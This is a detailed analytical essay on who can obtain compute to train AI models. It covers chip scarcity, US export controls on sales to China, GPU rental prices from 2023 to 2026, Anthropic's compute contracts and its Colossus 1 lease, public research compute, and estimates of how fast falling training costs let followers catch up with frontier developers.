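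There is good evidence that customers are queuing for Nvidia's chips. In November 2026 the investment bank Jefferies forecast that new US export rules might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that the rules would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of demand for its newest chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress had an obvious interest in reassuring investors, but her answer makes sense only if other customers are waiting to buy whatever the rules stop Nvidia from selling.

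Scarcity leads to queues partly because so few companies can supply what goes into a chip. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of each supplier's percentage share of a market and reaches 10,000 when there is one supplier. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, scores 8,100. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because a single company makes them. Akimitsu argues that the main danger from such suppliers is losing the input altogether, since even a large price rise would barely affect the finished product. The H100 figures fit this argument, because if the chip became 20% more expensive to make and Nvidia passed on the extra cost, the $34,000 price would rise by only about 3%. Buyers can afford that, but spending more won't increase the number of chips the factories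 can make this year.

Interest on borrowed money, which the standard estimates leave out, can also be substantial. The hypothetical run in the previous section used a $400 million cluster for 90 days, at an amortised hardware cost of $23 million. If the developer still owed the full price of the cluster, interest at 5% a year would add about $5 million to the run's cost, and interest at 10% about $10 million. A company that can borrow cheaply, or pay from its profits, therefore trains for less than a start-up with the same chips.

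The supplier can narrow this gap for customers it chooses. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Nvidia will keep investing in newer cloud companies and guaranteeing their obligations if they meet conditions such as having financing in place. A guarantee makes lending to such a company less risky, so it should lower the company's interest rate without changing the price of a chip.

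### When money cannot buy the chip

Export controls are the clearest example of why a developer that can pay for chips may still be unable to get them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and it changed the rules twice in 2026.

The first change loosened the export rules in January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the US government would refuse a licence to export Nvidia's H200, its equivalents or weaker chips to China. Officials now consider each application individually. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China cannot exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United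 States. These conditions in effect give American buyers priority over Chinese ones. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips, which incur a 25% tariff when they enter the country.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, but the Trump administration never agreed.

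Few H200s seem to have reached Chinese developers. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reported the first shipments in late August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted imports because it wants its companies to depend less on American technology. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, says several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while roughly 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. With 10,000 chips, a developer would need almost three years to match the 246 million chip-hours used to train Grok 4.

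The second change, on 16 November, tightened the rules on renting chips. Chinese companies could previously avoid the export controls by using American chips in other countries' data centres. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. A developer limited to 750 H100s would take 37 years to complete Grok 4's training run.

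Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if a data centre starts using them to serve restricted companies. How much access the rule will remove is not yet clear, because officials will decide applications case by case and have not explained which factors they will consider. The government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

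Nvidia told data-centre operators in early November that 51% of their business must come from customers outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China in 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate for official sales of Nvidia chips to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, so smuggled chips may outnumber legal ones. The smuggling estimate doesn't include black-market prices or how much extra buyers paid. For chips bought legally, the 25% tariff adds $7,500 to the price of a $30,000 chip if the seller passes on all of it.

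Smuggling makes a developer's costs harder to estimate even when the normal price of a chip is well known. If smugglers charged a premium, an estimate based on the normal price would be too low. The estimator would also need to know how many chips the developer bought, which a developer that had bought them illegally would have reason to hide.

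## Renting, borrowing and being granted compute

Renting the 10,000 chips in the invented run for 90 days at $2.50 per chip-hour costs $54 million, while buying them costs $400 million. If every developer with $54 million could rent that cluster for exactly 90 days, many organisations that could never own the hardware could train a model of this size.

Renting can cost less than buying for a short project. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) compared the cost of buying and renting a server with eight A100s. Buying it cost less than $200,000, while reserving one on Amazon's cloud for five years cost about $650,000, more than three times as much. At that rate, the rent takes about 18 months to reach the purchase price, and many projects finish long before then. But the rate depends on a five-year reservation. A customer who wants the server for three months usually pays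 more per hour, if one is available at all.

### What the hourly price leaves out

Rental prices depend on how long the customer commits. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the market by contract length. Customers who need chips for less than three months can rent "on demand" at a posted price, but most rentals are on contracts of six months or more. Neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, mostly want contracts of at least a year and prefer two or three. AI developers sign the longest contracts, four or five years, for clusters of roughly 24,000 to 48,000 or more Nvidia GB300 chips.

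A minimum rental term can make a developer pay for more compute than its training run uses. Suppose the owner of the 10,000 chips will not rent them for less than a year. In March 2026 a one-year H100 contract cost about $2.35 per chip-hour, so the year would cost $206 million, although the run needs only $51 million worth of chip-hours. Providers also typically want a quarter of the money in advance, so the developer would have to pay about $51 million, the price of the entire run, before training starts. A two-year contract at the same rate would cost slightly more than buying the cluster.

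A developer can use the remaining nine months to run experiments or serve customers, and SemiAnalysis has heard of renters subletting part of their clusters. The minimum term is therefore a bigger obstacle for an organisation, such as a drug company, that trains one model and then has no other use for the chips.

The price per chip-hour also doesn't measure how many chips a customer can get in one place. In early 2026, when SemiAnalysis tried to find just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Renting 64 chips from each of 156 data centres would provide about 10,000, but they would be little use for an ordinary training run, which needs its chips in one connected cluster.

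Customers may have to wait as well. According to SemiAnalysis, all the capacity due to open before August or September was already booked that spring. SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges rentals, so it has some incentive to describe the market as frantic, and much of its evidence is anecdotal. But Anthropic, a buyer, reported the same shortage to investors.

### H100 rents from 2023 to 2026

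SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* has the longest price series, covering early 2023 to April 2026. It includes a price range for one-year contracts, based on surveys of buyers and sellers, and a composite index that combines survey results with prices from clouds and online marketplaces.

| Period | Composite index, per H100-hour | One-year contract, middle half of prices |
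|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | not given | $2.10–2.70 |

Contract prices fell by more than 40% between 2023 and October 2025, then rose by 38% in five months. The composite index did not reflect this rise and was slightly lower in March than in October. This may be because, according to SemiAnalysis, providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so when demand grows, the chips run out before the price moves. On-demand H100s had sold out by February, and a posted price is not much use as a measure of access when nobody can rent the chips.

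Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, put the year's increase in GPU-hour prices at about 30% and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Rents kept rising after that. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) cites figures from another price tracker, Silicon Data, showing H100 rents rising from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August. On 1 October, the neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

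By October, reports of a third series, from Ornn Data, gave different figures for the rise. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35% for the H100 since January, and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54%. The Russian article's figures for different chips range from 9% to 143%. Asianet Newsable gives the same range, but for how far rents were above the level they would have reached if chips lost value steadily over six years. The 54% may therefore be a comparison with that hypothetical level, which would make 35% the better figure for the actual rise.

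If Silicon Data's figure is right, renting an H100 in August 2026 cost about as much as it had on a one-year contract in 2023. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues assume, an H100 should have lost about 60% of its value in those three years. An amortised estimate for a run on H100s in late 2026 would therefore be far below what a renter would pay.

### What a price rise means for access

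When rents rise, a fixed budget buys less compute. At $1.70 per chip-hour, $10 million buys 5.9 million chip-hours, but at $2.40 it buys 4.2 million. Someone willing to pay more is using the other chips. Higher rents also raise the estimated cost of training even when the amount of compute used stays the same. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would cost about $740 million at $3 per chip-hour, 50% more than the published estimate.

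The price increase affects new customers first. World Journal points out that customers who signed fixed-price contracts in the previous two years were paying less than the current price by August 2026, and they will keep doing so until those contracts end. SemiAnalysis reports that AI developers have also been renewing their H100 contracts, so those chips do not come back onto the market. A newcomer with the same budget as a developer that rented early may therefore get neither the chips nor the lower price.

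During a shortage, even an offer well above the market price can fail. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* describes a customer in China who offered 100,000 yuan a month for each H100 server in September 2026. This was 18% above the top of the usual range, but nobody had servers to rent for the three months the customer wanted. Export controls make China an unusual market, so this case doesn't show how common such failures are elsewhere.

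Before late 2025, providers had spare chips and competed for customers, so anyone who could pay the going rate could probably find chips to rent. Prices were a better guide to access then. By early 2026, multiplying chip-hours by price gave only the minimum a new customer would need to spend.

### How the largest renters get their chips

Other companies own the vast majority of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's.

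Their contracts are very different from hourly rentals. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a confidential prospectus, says that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade. About 80% of this is either owed whether or not Anthropic uses the compute, or committed under contracts it cannot cancel. That share consists of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $161.2 billion for equipment leases connected with Broadcom. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay the difference.

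Other totals measure different things. In October, MarketWatch arrived at $807 billion by adding possible spending to firm commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic's public filing redacts its own total.

A neocloud can use a five-year contract of this size from a reliable customer to get a loan for the chips. SemiAnalysis describes deals in which a hyperscaler signs the neocloud's contract and passes the compute on to an AI developer, so the lender relies on the hyperscaler's credit. A university with $50 million in the bank may be able to pay for a training run, but it cannot make a commitment that would secure a loan like this.

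Even Anthropic has not been able to get all the compute it wants. It told investors in its public filing that customer demand had consistently exceeded the compute available. It also linked its rising revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Its access in 2026 therefore depended partly on contracts it had signed in 2025 or earlier.

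### Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from its competitor xAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, was by then part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Colossus 1 held more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 300,000 H100e by Epoch AI's estimate. The deal also included part of a second site, Colossus 2. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a cheaper first two months.

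*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found a total of about 325,000 GPUs in SpaceX's final prospectus. In a month, that many chips supply about 237 million chip-hours, almost as many as Grok 4's training run used. The monthly payment is about two and a half times the estimated cost of that run.

The rent works out at $5.27 per chip-hour, more than twice the price of a one-year H100 contract that spring. It is higher partly because some of the chips are faster than H100s. The chips in Colossus 1 average about 1.4 H100e each, and if the rest were similar, the rent would be about $3.90 per H100e-hour. Epoch AI thought Anthropic might be paying a large premium, which is plausible for a customer that needed chips immediately.

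SpaceX may have been willing to rent out Colossus 1 because it was not well suited to training. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with communication delays and mismatched chips when connecting the site to its other data centres. Anthropic intended to use the capacity mainly to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. If these reports are right, a count of H100e would overstate how much Colossus 1 added to anyone's ability to train a large model.

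The contract made Anthropic dependent on a direct competitor. SpaceX said in a filing quoted by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting out capacity there. Under the original terms, either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months, so a 100-day training run could outlast the notice period. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the chips, or use them for its own models, if the deal ended.

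The two companies later extended the arrangement. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's October filing describes up to $120.5 billion of spending, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. The earliest either company can give notice is January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. SpaceX has come to depend on Anthropic too. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, so cutting Anthropic off would be expensive for SpaceX.

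Anthropic's other large suppliers are also competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it compute, own shares in it, distribute its models and develop their own. CNA reports that Anthropic warned investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its interests, and that it could suffer if suppliers cut off its compute or raised the price. Anthropic is now leasing more chips directly. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) describes a plan in which partners provide the buildings and power, while Anthropic leases the chips.

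### Paying with shares and credits

A developer can also get compute from one of its investors. Suppose a cloud company buys $1 billion of a start-up's shares, and the start-up agrees to spend $800 million of that on the investor's cloud. In effect, the start-up has paid for that compute with shares. The price per chip-hour may not be a market price, because the investor could charge more for compute and pay more for the shares in return.

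Anthropic has this kind of agreement with AMD, a rival of Nvidia. AMD committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply compute that Anthropic expects to be worth more than $20 billion. CNA does not say that Anthropic must spend the $5 billion on AMD's compute. If Anthropic does spend it there, AMD's money could cover up to a quarter of a $20 billion bill.

Deals that exchange compute for shares make a developer's budget a poor guide to its access to compute. A start-up with little cash can train a large model if a chip owner wants its shares. An equally capable group with no shares to sell, such as a university department, cannot make such a deal.

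Universities are more likely to receive cloud credits, which researchers can spend only on the donor's services. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) studied 104,226 scientific papers that cited AI models. Papers that acknowledged industry credits were less likely to use open-weight models than other papers from the same field and year with the same type of funder. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or time on a supercomputer were more likely to use open-weight models and to modify or build on a model.

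This does not show that credits cause researchers to choose closed models. Researchers who already wanted a closed model had good reason to apply for credits. The study also counts credits for paid model services, such as OpenAI's, together with credits for renting chips, and only credits for renting chips give researchers access to compute for training.

### Compute without a market price

Governments give some researchers free compute through programmes such as Europe's EuroHPC and the US National AI Research Resource. The American programme's pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years (Allen and Taufer, 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*). In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre that will run a permanent version of the programme.

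Granted compute is rationed by reviewers and administrators rather than by price. In ACCESS, an older American programme, researchers can get a small allocation quickly but have to compete for a large one. Applying takes time and expertise, and well-funded universities have more of both. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

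Public compute can be enough to train a large language model, as BigScience showed with BLOOM in 2022. A respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues that Swiss universities would soon share a large cluster of H100s, which the researchers confirmed would have 10,000 chips. In a week, those chips could supply 1.68 million chip-hours, about as many as Meta used to train Llama 2-70B on slower A100s. In 100 days, they could supply 24 million, a tenth of what Grok 4 took. If Swiss researchers agreed to give one project the whole cluster, they could easily match a leading open model of 2023, but they would still be far from the frontier of 2025.

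Most academics have access to much less compute. In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about how much compute they could use for a single project or experiment. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four A100s would take 49 years to supply the chip-hours used to train Llama 2-70B. Some respondents waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several servers, so they could not have trained a large model even with many chips.

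The survey had only 50 respondents, at 35 institutions, and most were PhD students. The researchers found them through social media, Slack groups and word of mouth, which may have attracted people who were unhappy with their computing resources. The survey is also more than two years old, though Allen and Taufer still relied on it in November 2026.

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), an earlier survey of NLP researchers at universities and companies, suggests that the typical figure is about right but that access varies enormously. About 88% of respondents together had less than 10% of the GPUs, an average of five or six each. Fifteen people, under 7% of the sample, reported more than 100 GPUs each and had 86% of the total between them. These shares are rough because colleagues who share a cluster may have counted the same chips twice.

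## How efficiency changes what a dollar of training buys

When chips cost $2.50 an hour, how good a model a developer can train on its budget depends on three kinds of efficiency. The first is price-performance, the rated computing speed per dollar of hardware. The second is how many operations the developer gets from that hardware during a run, which depends on utilisation and number format. The third is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation a training method needs to reach a given level of performance.

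### From dollars to operations

The price of a given level of AI hardware performance falls by about a third each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, which is equivalent to a 33% annual fall in price. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a cost model for AI-generated content, fits a trend to Epoch's hardware data and finds that the price of 16-bit arithmetic falls by 30% a year, or by 41% if the trend also counts the faster, less precise number formats on newer chips.

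The improvement comes in jumps. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell chips grew to more than half of new spending. Developers in China, which cannot legally import Blackwell chips, have missed much of that gain. Developers that rent chips benefit only if rental prices also fall, and H100 rental prices rose in 2026.

The amount of computation a chip delivers also depends on the developer using it. Suppose two teams, Hazel and Ivy, each pay $54 million to rent 10,000 identical chips for 90 days. The chips are rated at 1,000 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the space.

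| Team | Number format | Rated speed, trillion operations a second | Utilisation | Speed achieved | Total for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 16-bit | 1,000 | 25% | 250 | 1.9×10²⁵ FLOP |
| Ivy | 8-bit | 2,000 | 40% | 800 | 6.2×10²⁵ FLOP |

Ivy gets 3.2 times as much computation for the same money. Better utilisation accounts for a factor of 1.6 and the number format for a factor of 2.

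This comparison overstates Ivy's advantage. An 8-bit number is less exact, and rounding errors can spoil a training run, so developers usually keep the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. If a quarter of Ivy's operations had to stay at 16-bit, its advantage would drop to about 2.6. The gain in useful training may be smaller still, because a FLOP count gives exact and inexact operations equal weight. High utilisation is also harder to reach at 8-bit, since a chip that calculates faster spends more time waiting for data. Finally, the comparison leaves out what Ivy paid its engineers to raise utilisation from 25% to 40%.

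An outsider who knows only the cost would conclude that Hazel and Ivy had used the same amount of compute. Even with more information, an outsider can't always tell how efficiently a lab used its chips. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 imply about 560 trillion operations a second from each H100. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers and twice that for 8-bit. Grok 4's training speed would therefore be 57% utilisation at 16-bit, which would be very good, or 28% at 8-bit, which would be mediocre.

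### The cost of a model and the cost of matching it

Training a new model that performs as well as GPT-4 costs less every year, because chips get cheaper and methods improve. The amount OpenAI spent on GPT-4's final training run is fixed, although estimates of it may improve.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives two examples of the falling cost of a fixed level of performance. Training a program to classify ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 each year.

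OpenAI trained GPT-3 with the chips and methods of 2020, while Mosaic could use what the field had learned since. Mosaic's claim therefore doesn't show that the estimate for GPT-3 was too high or that OpenAI wasted its money. People often miss this when they compare a pioneer's cost with a follower's, as many did with the low training cost that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for a model in late 2024.

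GPT-3's original training cost indicates who could have trained it in 2020. It is a poor guide to who could train an equally good model in 2026, and it becomes less reliable every year as training becomes more efficient.

### How fast training methods improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. An influential 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which considered only pre-training, found that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Two estimates from December 2025 are higher.

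Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They assumed that capability depends on compute and on the quality of the training method:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The slope k is how much capability rises as compute grows, and b measures the quality of the method. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes from the same generation of Meta's Llama, which Meta had trained with the same methods and data. The average for three generations was 0.168. They could then calculate b for every other model whose compute they knew. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

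e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on k, and the estimate of k comes from only twelve models. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models alone gives a factor of 4 a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20. A low k means extra compute adds little capability, so the calculation attributes more of the progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no algorithmic progress. They got a factor of 9 when they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

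The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, takes a simpler approach in its post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*. It sorts models into capability levels using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, it tracks the record for the least training compute used to reach it and measures how fast that record fell between 2023 and 2025. Across levels, the record fell by a weighted average factor of about 60 a year and a median factor of 16.

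The results for single levels range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30,000 a year, which suggests that something other than better methods affects them. Grok 3 was the first model at one of these levels, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. Training did not become ten times more efficient in that week, so xAI had probably used far more compute than it needed.

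A commenter on the post argued that newer models look better partly because developers train them with the tests in mind. Newer models also often reason at length before answering, which moves some of the cost from training to use. The post's overall estimate is a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The commenter forecast that the record for one level would fall by a factor of about 13 by September 2026, which is fairly close to the post's estimate despite their disagreement.

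| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | about 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The models with the best methods | 9 times (3 to 40) |
| MIRI's post, 2025 | The cheapest way yet to match an existing level | 16 or 60 times; overall view 20 (2 to 200) |

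These estimates differ partly because matching a capability is easier than reaching it for the first time. A follower knows that the goal is possible, and it can train its model on the output of a better one (distillation). MIRI's estimate includes those savings. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled, but including them changed the factor only from 6 to 5, so distillation can't explain most of the gap. Selecting record-holders probably explains more of it, because a model whose compute Epoch has underestimated is likely to look like a record-holder.

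*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, November 2025) found a factor of about 3 a year, but for the cost of running a model at a given level of performance rather than the cost of training one. The researchers reached that figure by looking only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

A single annual rate may also be misleading because some efficiency gains seem to depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Other improvements, such as a better procedure for adjusting the model's weights, seemed to help small and large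 runs equally. But if the most important inventions save more at larger scale, a frontier developer gains more from them than a university that adopts the same methods.

The catch-up rate is the most relevant of these for access, because a latecomer benefits whether it saves compute through invention or imitation. It is also the least certain. The rate also depends on the leaders' behaviour, since a developer that keeps competitors from using its model makes distillation harder.

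### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues use a simple model to work out who gains when training becomes more efficient. They describe two effects:

- The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more organisations can reach it.
- The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so organisations that could already reach that level can now go beyond it.

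In a simple scenario, a large investor reaches a new capability first. As efficiency improves, a company with a moderate budget reaches it too, and eventually so does a small research group. By then the large investor has used the same improvements to move further ahead, which is called the performance effect. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, suggests how large this effect could be. It projected that frontier runs could use 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Better methods could make that compute as effective as a million times GPT-4's, so whoever paid for the 1,000-fold increase in compute would get another factor of 1,000 from algorithmic progress.

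The formula that Ho and colleagues use makes it possible to put numbers on this. Suppose the leader always spends R times as much as the follower, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year for both:

gap in capability = k × ln R

lag in years = ln R ÷ ln g

If the leader spends ten times as much as the follower, the follower is 2.1 years behind when efficiency improves threefold a year and about one year behind when it improves ninefold. Faster efficiency progress shortens the delay but does not narrow the gap in capability, because g does not appear in the first formula.

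The conclusion of Pilz and colleagues depends on three stated assumptions: every organisation's spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from efficiency improvements, and organisations can use only the models they train themselves. They also treat compute as the main determinant of a model's capability, though they note that large training runs also need talented engineers.

All three assumptions are false to some degree. The largest investors have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret, so their lead could grow. Released weights narrow it by giving people models they could never have trained. Performance ceilings also help followers. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer gains almost nothing by spending more on that task, and everyone else can catch up. Heim and Pilz say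 in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the same work, that it is far from clear how competition between developers will change. That seems right, since the model based on these assumptions leaves out much of what would decide the outcome.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are a useful test of this account because many of their developers have less compute than the leading closed developers. If all developers were equally efficient, one with far less compute should be years behind.

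A comparison from 2025 contradicts that prediction by a wide margin. The data behind *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* show Grok 4 passing 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model, passed the same mark 82 days later. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's. Under the formula, a developer with so much less compute should have needed 2.7 years to catch up if efficiency improved sixfold a year, and 14 months even if it improved 60-fold.

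The comparison exaggerates DeepSeek's achievement. Grok 4 used an unusual amount of compute for its capability, and the figures for most models leave out post-training. Closed models with unknown compute may also have passed 65 points before Grok 4 did, which would put DeepSeek more than 82 days behind the leaders. Still, these problems would have to be very large to account for the difference between a lag of three months and one of 2.7 years. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek used compute much more efficiently than xAI, so the assumption of equal efficiency fails.

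At the speed per chip that Epoch's Grok 4 estimates imply, DeepSeek's training run of 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.9 million H100-hours and cost about $4 million at $2 an hour. The 10,000 H100s that Swiss universities planned to share could do that much computing in eight days. To produce such a model, the universities would also need DeepSeek's methods, data and engineers, and some of these may be scarcer for them than compute.

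The evidence for 2026 is less direct. Stanford HAI reports that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost closed. Many of the leading Chinese models have open weights, which suggests that open-weight models have stayed close to the frontier. But Stanford HAI also questions the reliability of the benchmarks and says it is hard to keep evaluations current as models improve. If two models score close to the maximum on a test, the test can't show how much better one is. Public comparisons also leave out companies' best internal models.

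Models with similar capabilities can require very different amounts of compute to train. DeepSeek's model came close to Grok 4's score with less than 1% of the computation, so we can't infer from the scores that DeepSeek had access to anything like xAI's chips.

### Cheaper to match, more expensive to lead

Training can become cheaper and more exclusive at the same time. Suppose the best model today costs $100 million to train. The cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year, while the cost of a frontier run grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found.

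| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching today's best model | $100 million | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |
| Training the best model of that year | $100 million | $240 million | $576 million | $1.4 billion |

Suppose today's best model costs $100 million to train, and that in two years matching it will cost $11 million while training the new best model will cost $576 million. Suppose also that twelve organisations can spend $100 million on a training run, a hundred can spend $11 million, and four can spend $576 million. If budgets stay the same, the number of organisations that can match today's best model will rise from twelve to a hundred over those two years, but the number that can train the best model will fall from twelve to four. The frontier will become more concentrated because the cost of training there will have risen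 faster than budgets.

An organisation that kept spending $100 million a year would still make progress, since after two years its training would be nine times as effective as at the start. The frontier run would be about 52 times as effective as the original, because it would benefit from the same ninefold improvement and cost 5.76 times as much. The organisation would then be about 11 months behind the frontier and would fall roughly another five months behind each year.

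Ho and colleagues provide some support for this picture. They estimate that a developer whose training compute never grew would still improve by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, while the frontier improves by 0.55, so it would fall a little over five months further behind each year. This estimate holds compute constant rather than spending, so a developer with a constant budget should do slightly better as chips get cheaper.

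The threefold annual fall in the example is probably a conservative estimate. A sixfold improvement in methods, combined with Epoch's estimate for hardware, would make a given capability about nine times cheaper each year, and the cost of matching today's best model would fall to $1.3 million in two years. At the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, only hardware would improve, and the cost would fall to $45 million over the same period. The cost of a frontier run may also rise faster than in the example. At Epoch AI's current estimate of 3.5 times a year, it would reach $1.2 billion after two years. In all these cases, training a frontier model becomes more expensive while matching today's best model becomes cheaper, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

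The relevant cost depends on what the model is for. A hospital that needs software to summarise patient records may be satisfied with a model as good as today's best, in which case the $11 million figure applies. A company competing to have the best programming assistant has to consider the $576 million figure.

### The price of using a model

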